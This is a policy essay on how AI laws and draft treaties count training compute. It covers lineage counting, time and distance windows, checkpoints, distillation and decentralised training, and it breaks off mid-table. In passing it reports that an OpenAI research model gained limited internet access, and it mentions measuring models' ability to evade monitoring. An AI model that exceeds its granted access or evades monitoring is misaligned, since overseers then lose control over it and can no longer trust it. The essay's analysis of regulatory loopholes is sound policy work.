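The case is less clear for the verification triggers, because a delay of 0.2 second can remove a right to measure. Even there, a better rule would probably do more than a standard. The two countries could add the yields of all nearby tests less than two seconds apart when deciding what the other side may inspect or measure, and keep the 0.1-second window for the 150 kt limit. The two 30 kt devices would then count as 60 kt for measurement. To avoid this, a country would have to wait at least two seconds between explosions, which would give distant seismometers a better chance of showing that there were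 two.

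## What current AI rules count towards one model's training

The European Union and California use lineage counting, which means they add up the compute behind a model's weights, whenever and wherever the developer used it. New York will do the same from January 2027. No AI law in force uses a window of time or distance to decide which compute to count.

Lineage counting is simple as long as a developer keeps training the same weights, because all of that training counts towards the total, however long the pauses. It is harder when the developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, called a teacher. The table shows how six laws and proposals handle this and other cases.

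| Rule | Unit and threshold | Compute behind earlier weights | Compute behind a teacher | Failed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with 2025 guidelines | A model, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Counts | Appears to count | Probably don't count |
| California's SB 53 | A model, above 10²⁶ operations | Counts | Probably doesn't count | Probably don't count |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | A model, above 10²⁶ operations | Counts | Probably doesn't count | Probably don't count |
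| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | A model, above 10²⁶ operations | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| US Commerce Department proposal (2024, never adopted) | A training run, above 10²⁶ operations | Unclear | Not specified | A failed run counts if it is large enough by itself |
| Draft international agreement (2025) | A training run, above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for later training | Not added to a later run | Doesn't count | Count within a large search for the best settings |

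Several of these rules include time periods, but none of them affects the total. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model meets the threshold or is likely to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commerce Department's proposal would have required quarterly reports on training planned for the next six months. California and New York apply some duties only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

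### The European count

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Act presumes a model matches the most advanced ones if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act classifies such a model as having "systemic risk" and gives its provider extra safety duties. The provider may contest the presumption.

Recital 111 of the Act explains what "cumulative" means. The total covers activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, and the recital gives three examples:

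- Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text.
- Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material.
- Synthetic data generation means having a model write text for use in training.

Trial runs whose weights the developer discards probably do not count towards this total, although what engineers learn from them may improve the final model.

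The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts as development of the same model. Renaming a further-trained version therefore doesn't restart the compute count. For a distilled model, meaning one trained to imitate a larger model, the count includes the compute used for the larger model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

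Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This test appears to have a gap. If four companies modify a model in turn, and each uses 30% as much compute as the original training, the final model's total training compute is 2.2 times the original, but no company has exceeded the one-third threshold.

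### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, the total includes the first run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial change to the model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same counting rule (New York State Senate, 2026).

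Neither statute defines a training run, and a definition is mostly unnecessary because the later stages count whether or not they belong to the original run.

The statutes count compute per model but place duties on developers. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on a frontier model to meet the threshold. Suppose a company spends 10²⁴ operations fine-tuning another company's model, which took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The result is a frontier model, because the total includes the original training run. But the company that fine-tuned it probably isn't a frontier developer, because its own compute was only a hundredth of the threshold.

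SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have handled fine-tuning differently, giving it its own count and threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created another covered model.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. Lineage counting is hard to verify, because an outsider would need records of every stage of a model's training, perhaps from several companies.

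### One model under two counts

Suppose a developer trains a large teacher model and uses it to generate training text for a smaller one. The developer tests settings in trial runs and discards the results, then trains the smaller model from scratch and finishes with reinforcement learning.

| Stage | FLOP | EU count | California count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0 |
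| Generating text with the teacher | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 0 |
| Discarded trial runs | 2 × 10²⁴ | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-training the smaller model | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| **Total** | **6.9 × 10²⁵** | **6.7 × 10²⁵** | **6 × 10²⁴** |

The EU total is about eleven times the Californian one, almost entirely because it includes the teacher's compute. That compute also puts the smaller model far above the EU threshold. Without it, the total would be 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

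California's total could be higher than the table shows. The statute lists what the total "shall include", so a regulator could argue that the list is incomplete and that generating the text counts too. Counting it would add only 10²⁴ operations.

The smaller model in the example is far below California's present threshold, but the threshold may fall. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. Even at 10²⁵, the smaller model would fall outside the law under California's way of counting.

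In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning. backslashN calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since smaller stocks of chips may be enough to train a dangerous model. A reply in the thread notes that McCandlish referred to "most" models, so the strongest ones may have taken more.

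### Rules that count by the run

American federal policy moved from counting computation per model to counting it per training run. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it included no method for adding up several stages of training. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a requirement to report any training run above the same threshold.

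The proposal defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and mentioned both pre-training and fine-tuning. It left unclear whether the two stages made one run or two. If a company had used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, it would have had to report them if they counted as one run of 1.2 × 10²⁶, but not if they counted as two. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never adopted the rule.

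Those rules only required reports. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. A more detailed draft came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose three thresholds:

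- Above 10²² FLOP, a training run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, the draft bans post-training, which is any training after the pre-training stage.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it bans any training run.

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters (its weights and similar numbers) by a learning or search method. This includes large-scale searches in which a developer trains many versions with different settings and keeps the best, so the discarded versions count too, at least if they belong to one search.

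The draft treats pre-training and post-training as separate runs and has no clause that adds successive runs together. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and then does ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each. Every run is below its limit, but the total is 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the limit for one pre-training run. This gap is probably an oversight, because the commentary on the draft describes its thresholds as limits on "the total operations used to train an AI".

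The inspectors could close this gap, because each of the ten runs is large enough to need their approval and they may refuse it. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, but the draft also limits how many chips anyone may operate without monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10²² FLOP would take about a week on the largest cluster allowed without monitoring. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in runs of that size would take about two years.

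For models that exist when the agreement takes effect, the draft doesn't count past compute and treats all further training as post-training. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so governments couldn't recall them but could try to prevent large modifications.

Scher and colleagues cite the 150 kt limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for a numerical cap on training. They do not adopt the treaty's later rule for when several explosions count as one test, although ten training runs just below a cap raise much the same question as several devices in neighbouring shafts.

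### Hard cases for lineage counting

Adding up successive runs would close that gap, but this method needs further rules for models with more than one ancestor. Developers can merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes very little computation. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, makes two copies, fine-tunes each copy with another 10²⁴ FLOP and merges them. Adding the two copies' totals of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP gives 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold but counts the base model twice. If each stretch of training counts only once, the merged model's total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

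Counting each stretch of training once is the better rule, since copying a model adds no training. But it requires knowing that the two copies came from the same model, which may be difficult if different companies fine-tuned them.

Distillation is harder to count because the student model starts with fresh weights. If a rule traces lineage only through weights, a developer can transfer much of what a huge model has learned to a student without counting the huge model's compute. If the rule instead adds all of the teacher's compute to the student's, a tiny model trained with 10²¹ FLOP could count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model because it learned from the output of one, even if it can do very little.

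The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of the RAISE Act, covered a model (the "student") distilled from a frontier model (the "teacher") if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, $5 million would buy about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The rule was a compromise that took account of the teacher without adding its compute to the student's, and it did not cover very small students.

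New York's original RAISE Act counted only the cost of a model's "final training run", which excluded failed attempts. It also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. No other law here uses a total across models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendment removed both the cost threshold and the distillation clause. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the distillation clause was removed before the act could take effect.

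Generated data raises a milder version of the same problem. A rule could ignore the data's origin, count the compute used to generate it, or count the compute used to train the model that generated it. These choices give very different totals. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on one takes about six. A model with 100 billion weights would need about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. Training that model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 30 times as much.

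Counting only the compute used to generate synthetic data is the most practical choice when a developer produces the data itself, because the developer has the records. It works less well for text from the open web, where a developer often can't tell which passages a model generated, let alone how much compute that took.

An earlier model can help train a new one without contributing weights or data, for example by writing the training code or suggesting a more efficient method. None of these rules would count the earlier model's compute in that case. Weapon designers similarly learned from one test to the next, regardless of what the treaties counted as a test.

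### Limits on measured ability

A limit on what a model can do would avoid most of these problems, because it applies to the result of training. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a limit, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that developers can track during training.

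Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing models by how well they predict text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The test shows a model text that it has not seen in training and records the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens, the loss is

loss = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ).

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, when the loss is computed with natural logarithms. Lower values mean better predictions. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

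Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman then called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up.

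Under such a limit, it wouldn't matter whether the smaller model in the earlier example had learned from a teacher, or how many runs had produced it. A developer also couldn't gain by splitting training into stages.

Models might reach the limits quickly, however. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) studied OpenAI's figures for the loss of 13 models on code from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Models would cross that range in about seven weeks at the new rate, compared with about 11 months at the old one. That leaves little time to agree on whether the safeguards are adequate.

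Comparing losses between companies is also difficult, because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 2,000, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, if both companies test on the same text.

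Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The most serious problem with a limit on pre-training loss is that this loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports a comparison of several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point with GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 22 points apart.

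A limit on pre-training loss applies to the model before reinforcement learning, so the companies would still have to agree on where pre-training ends, which is part of the problem of defining a training run.

Kaplan also warned that a developer could, at almost no cost, make the training loss look worse without making the model less capable. Similarly, a country can weaken the seismic signal of a nuclear test without reducing the yield by firing the device in a large cavity. Finally, he objected that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

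He also suggested tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Testing the finished model would capture the gains from reinforcement learning. But the result would come too late to prevent the model's creation, though it could delay the model's use or the start of the next one.

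## Whether a time window could define one training run

A legislature could easily use a time window to define one training run, for example by counting all the training a company does within 30 days as a single run. Inspectors would then not have to trace a model's whole history. But this definition would fail as a cap on training compute, because a developer can stop partway through training, save the model and resume after the window closes.

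### Checkpoints

Training adjusts a model's weights in a long series of small steps, each using a new batch of text. At each step, software called the optimiser calculates how much to change each weight. A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything the next step needs. *LLMTailor* (2026), which presents a tool for combining checkpoints, lists the contents as the weights, the optimiser's data and some other details.

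Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, so a checkpoint for a model with 100 billion weights holds about 300 billion numbers. At four bytes each, that is 1.2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

Developers save checkpoints mainly because hardware fails. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) notes that when Meta trained its OPT language models on a cluster of 128 machines, the engineers could train for no more than a day or two before a failure stopped them. Saving has since become very fast. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint in under ten seconds for models with up to 40 billion weights.

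After a crash, the software usually loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the lost steps. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes a way to avoid repeating them, by combining the latest saved copy of each layer of the model and continuing from the step after the crash. A planned pause loses no steps, because the developer can save a checkpoint just before stopping. The developer can then resume an hour or a year later, on the same chips or newer ones.

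### Compute carries over from one stretch of training to the next

The argument against a short window has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A short time window can define the unit for a cap only if the capped quantity does not carry over from one unit to the next.
2. Training compute does carry over, because saved weights keep the effects of earlier training.
3. A short time window therefore cannot define the unit for a cap on training compute.

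The nuclear treaties fit the first premise, since a device gains no energy from another that went off three seconds earlier. Similarly, a daily limit on a painkiller works because the body clears most of each dose within a day. A daily limit gives much less protection against lead, because lead builds up in the bones and the harm depends on the total over many years.

The first premise applies to limits on the amount of compute but not to limits on the speed of training. A government that only wants to slow training down, and doesn't mind how much compute a model eventually receives, can use a time window even though compute carries over.

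Good evidence supports the second premise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment applying the same reinforcement learning recipe to two families of models, Qwen and Llama. Qwen's reasoning improved greatly, but the recipe failed completely on Llama. The guide attributes the difference to earlier training, which had already taught Qwen to check and correct its own work. So the results of the later training depended on what the earlier training had left in the weights.

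A developer can benefit from earlier compute without a full checkpoint. Without the optimiser's data, the developer can't resume the original training exactly where it stopped, but can start a fresh optimiser on the saved weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the coding company Cursor built two successive models, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published.

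Deleting the weights at the end of each window would not fully solve the problem either, because the developer could first distil the model into a new one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls this the "distillation loophole" when the count leaves out the first model's training.

### A 30-day window with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose a law caps a training run at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts all of a developer's training within any 30 days as one run. This is a total window, like the 0.1 second for weapon tests. A developer trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, saves a checkpoint and waits 31 days. It then trains the same weights with another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and continues this way until it has completed four blocks. No 30-day period contains training from more than one block, so each block stays under the cap. But the model's training has used 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total,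 60% more than the cap.

The developer needs just one of the three pauses. Two blocks add up to only 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it could run two back to back, wait 31 days and run the other two.

The same law would also forbid training that there is no reason to forbid. If a developer trains ten unrelated small models within 30 days, using 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for each, the total of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds the cap, even though each model used only a fifth of the cap and none contributed to the others.

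The law could avoid this second error by adding up only training on the same weights. The ten models would then pass, but so would the four blocks. Once inspectors know which stretches of training share weights, they can add them all up, and the window would only leave out some of the compute.

A limit based on size would do better here. Pistillo and Villalobos warn in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that a developer could keep a model below a threshold and then train it further. They recommend that American rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found that fine-tuning with 14.4% improved performance significantly, by about 2%. Each later block in the example is as large as the original training, so all of them would count, however long the developer waited.

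### What a pause costs

One objection is that pauses are expensive. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips, according to the research group Epoch AI. If the owner spreads that cost over five years, an idle month wastes nearly $600 million.

The delay is also long compared with the training. An H100 can do up to 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the data centre's chips would finish a block of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 40 hours. Four blocks would take about a week without pauses, or about 100 days with three 31-day pauses.

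But during a pause, the developer can use the chips to answer customers' questions, which isn't training. If the window covers only training on the same weights, the developer can also alternate between training two models. Pauses give researchers time too. Lorica notes Anthropic's warning that companies held back by a limit on pre-training could use the time to find better ways to train.

The saved weights still lose some of their competitive value during the pauses, because rivals' methods keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, a rival starting 31 days later needs about 9% less compute to match the first block, and one starting 93 days later needs about 24% less. The weights therefore keep most of their value through these delays.

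A leading AI company can survive a pause in training, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company stopped some of its training for two weeks over security concerns. It paused training of its most capable models again after a research model gained limited internet access in September, and had resumed by 24 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). OpenAI wasn't trying to escape a legal window, but a company that was could plan its pauses in advance and would probably find them easier to manage.

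A much longer window, such as one year on the same weights, would deter many developers from pausing training to evade the count. After a year, a rival could get the same result with about a third of the compute, so starting again would often make more sense than waiting. But old compute would still drop out of the count, so someone who downloaded a large model a year after its release could train it further without counting the original training.

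### How long training runs last

Even without deliberate pauses, a window has to be longer than the event it contains. A fission explosion takes less than a millionth of a second, so the 0.1-second window for weapon tests is at least 100,000 times longer. Large training runs last for months, so a window for one would have to be even longer than that.

Sevilla and colleagues argued in 2022 that very long runs are inefficient. In their simplest model, a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and buys all its chips when training starts. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to work, while starting later buys better chips for the same money. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a rate *g* per year, a developer that starts *L* years before the deadline gets compute proportional to

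*L* × *e*^(−*gL*).

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. They estimated *g* at 0.281, which gives a run of about 3.6 years. Better algorithms and growing budgets are further reasons to start later. The table shows how these change the result.

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
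| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets, with new chips added during training | 10.2 months |

Their main estimate was 14 to 15 months. They added the 10.2-month case only in May 2026, after a reader worked out how to combine better algorithms with the option of adding chips.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong responded to *The longest training run* by asking why companies wouldn't move partly trained models to new hardware, and expected strong incentives to reuse earlier models. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found that the lengths of past runs were consistent with most of the upper limits in *The longest training run* but did not support the model behind them.

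The limit on worthwhile run length seems to have become shorter since 2022, while runs have become longer. In 2025, Epoch AI studied 38 large language models and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimated that the longest worthwhile run was 8.6 months and expected runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. On the central estimates, the largest runs would last about seven or eight months at the end of 2026.

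A 30-day total window would cover only a fraction of such a run. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a developer spread that much compute evenly over seven and a half months, no 30-day period would contain more than about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run would comply with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP without pausing, even though it used five times that amount in total.

In effect, the window turns a cap on compute into a limit on average speed. A developer that uses 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days averages about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. A developer that stays below that speed can train the same model indefinitely without reaching the cap.

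### Models that developers keep updating

A chain window solves the problem of long runs. If it joins stretches of training separated by 30 days or less, a continuous run of eight months counts as one run. But a chain window has no fixed end, and developers' training increasingly has no obvious stopping point.

Training a large model used to mean pre-training followed by a little fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a separate stage, called mid-training, between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Developers typically use 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected text for it, with extra science, mathematics and code. For a model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, mid-training would add about 1% to 5% to the pre-training compute. Some developers keep training the model after reinforcement learning, while customers use it.

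Cursor does this with Composer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if it shows no significant decline. A full cycle takes about five hours. For an earlier model that suggests code as the user types, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next step.

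Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then updates it every week with another 10²⁴. Under a 30-day chain window, every update would count as part of the same run because it falls within 30 days of the last, so the run would continue for as long as the updates do. The total would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after 50 updates, and the next update would put the run over the cap.

Counting all those updates is correct, since they all go into the same weights. But any duty that begins when a run ends, such as testing the finished model, would never begin. The developer could also end the run whenever it wanted by skipping updates for 31 days. After 50 updates, such a break would reset the count from 10²⁶ to zero without changing the model.

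A safety pause would have the same effect. The draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues lets an international body halt a training run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, until it judges that the run can safely proceed. The draft treats the resumed training as the same run. Under a 30-day chain window, a five-week investigation would instead reset the compute count to zero, just when inspectors had found a reason for concern.

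If the window covered all of a company's training, a chain would also join too much. A large developer trains something almost every day, so years of work on unrelated models would form a single run. Restricting the chain to the same weights avoids this, but the count would then depend on the delay between training periods, which doesn't affect how much training is in the weights. For example, Kimi K2.5's original training would count towards Composer 2 only if Cursor started soon enough after Moonshot finished.

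### Reporting periods, speed limits and presumptions

A fixed time period can still set when developers have to report. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each country to update its register of large chip clusters at least every 90 days. A law could similarly require a developer to report every 90 days how much compute it has added to each model since the last report. The developer in the weekly example would report about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each time, and the regulator would add this to the model's running total, which would not reset between reports.

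*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, two of which would explicitly limit computing speed. Miotti's limit is 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and Aguirre's is 10²⁰. Both proposals would also prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP in total. At the maximum permitted speed, a developer would need about three years to reach that total under Miotti's proposal and about four months under Aguirre's. The speed limit gives inspectors time to notice a forbidden run, and the limit on the total applies however slowly the developer trains.

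A time window could also serve as a legal presumption. The law would treat stretches of training by the same developer within, say, 30 days of each other as one run unless the developer showed that they were separate. If inspectors found two stretches of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP ten days apart, the developer would have to prove that the second didn't start from the first one's weights. Without the presumption, inspectors would have to prove that it did, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

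An honest developer could often do this easily. If the second model started from scratch, its first checkpoint contains random weights and predicts text no better than chance. Inspectors could test that checkpoint, then repeat a few training steps to see whether they produced the next checkpoint. The ten unrelated models would pass this test. Under the draft agreement, inspectors could already ask for checkpoints from any run above 10²² FLOP.

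The presumption should work in only one direction. If a gap of more than 30 days proved that two stretches of training were separate, a developer could escape the rule again by waiting 31 days. After a longer gap, inspectors should still be able to show that the weights were the same, and if they do, the compute should count in full.

The law could also use a presumption with no time limit. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes counting every computation that could have changed the final model if its result had been different. An earlier computation that could physically have affected a later one counts unless there is a clear reason to think the two are independent. This rule gives the right answer for the four blocks, because a change in the first would have altered the starting point of all the others. It also separates the ten unrelated models if the developer can show that none influenced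 another.

The drawback is that a large company would have to produce evidence about years of experiments, many of them tiny. A regulator with few inspectors could reasonably demand proof of independence only for large stretches of training close together in time, and investigate connections to older training when it had a specific reason to suspect them.

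## Whether a distance limit could define one training run

A distance limit is no better than a time limit at defining one training run. The chips training a model can be thousands of kilometres apart, and a single room may hold chips that are training unrelated models. Inspectors can still use location to decide which buildings to visit.

### Why chips need fast connections

Large training runs use thousands of chips at once. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different parts of the same batch of text. The groups then share and combine the changes they have calculated, so every copy starts the next step with the same weights. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips in a traditional data centre do this several times a second.

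Chips may sit idle while they wait for an update. The wait depends on distance and on bandwidth, which is the number of bits a connection carries per second. If an update of *S* bits travels a distance *D* over a connection with bandwidth *B*, it takes about

*t* = *D*/*v* + *S*/*B*,

where *v* is the speed of light in glass fibre, roughly 200,000 km per second. Light therefore takes 0.2 millisecond to cover 40 km, the longest link in the PNE Treaty's chain, and 20 milliseconds to cover 4,000 km. Real connections come close to these figures. The storage company WEKA, in *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), advertises a link between data centres with a round trip of 0.9 millisecond over 83 km of fibre, compared with 0.83 by this calculation.

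These delays are short compared with a training step on a very large model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* models a future run with steps of about 4.8 seconds. A delay of 20 milliseconds is 0.4% of that, and a delay of about 100 milliseconds, for a distance halfway round the Earth, would be 2%. Distance matters more when steps are shorter. If a step took a third of a second, 20 milliseconds would be 6% of it.

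Bandwidth usually matters more than distance. Suppose two groups of chips are training a model with a trillion weights, and each update contains one 16-bit number per weight, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The table compares this connection with WEKA's link and the network Epoch AI imagined for its future run.

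| Connection | Distance | Delay from distance | Time to send the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home internet, 60 megabits per second | Next door | Negligible | About three days |
| WEKA's link, 136 terabits per second | 83 km | 0.4 millisecond | 0.12 second |
| Epoch AI's imagined network, 6,000 terabits per second | 4,800 km | 24 milliseconds | 0.003 second |

Training this model together would be far harder for two neighbours with home internet than for two data centres at opposite ends of the 4,800 km network.

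### One company, several sites

Epoch AI's hypothetical run would use 23 data centres across the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts, more than almost any single place could supply. The model would have 72 trillion weights. Exchanging each update would take about 0.22 seconds, with only about a tenth of that time due to distance.

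If the chips did nothing else during the exchange, a 100-day run would take up to five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Nobody has trained a model on that scale, but companies already split training between sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and NVIDIA has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5. The distances between them are not public.

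Most large runs arguably still happen on one campus, so a distance limit would usually define a run correctly. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single site while they can get enough power there, because several sites mean more permits, more engineering and more points of failure. But it expects them to spread out once they need more than about 10 gigawatts. A distance limit would then fail for the largest runs, which are the ones a cap on training compute most needs to cover.

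### Exchanging updates less often

Sites with slow connections can still train a model together if they exchange updates less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) described the method that most later work builds on. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then combine the changes their copies have made since the shared starting point and continue from the result. With eight groups of chips, this worked as well as exchanging updates at every step, with 500 times less communication.

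Epoch AI reports that in later experiments, going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a run at one site, which would be expensive but not impossible.

Developers have since used related methods to train models over the ordinary internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest such run up to March 2026. Up to 20 participants trained at a time, each expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. They alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, which they compressed more than 146-fold before sending. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 different participants contributed.

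*Agora* (2026) describes a run that relied mostly on consumer graphics chips and divided both the model and the text between machines. The table compares these two runs with INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that accepted only approved participants. The compute figures assume six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants | Reported effect of spreading out |
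|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 at a time | 18% of the time spent exchanging updates |
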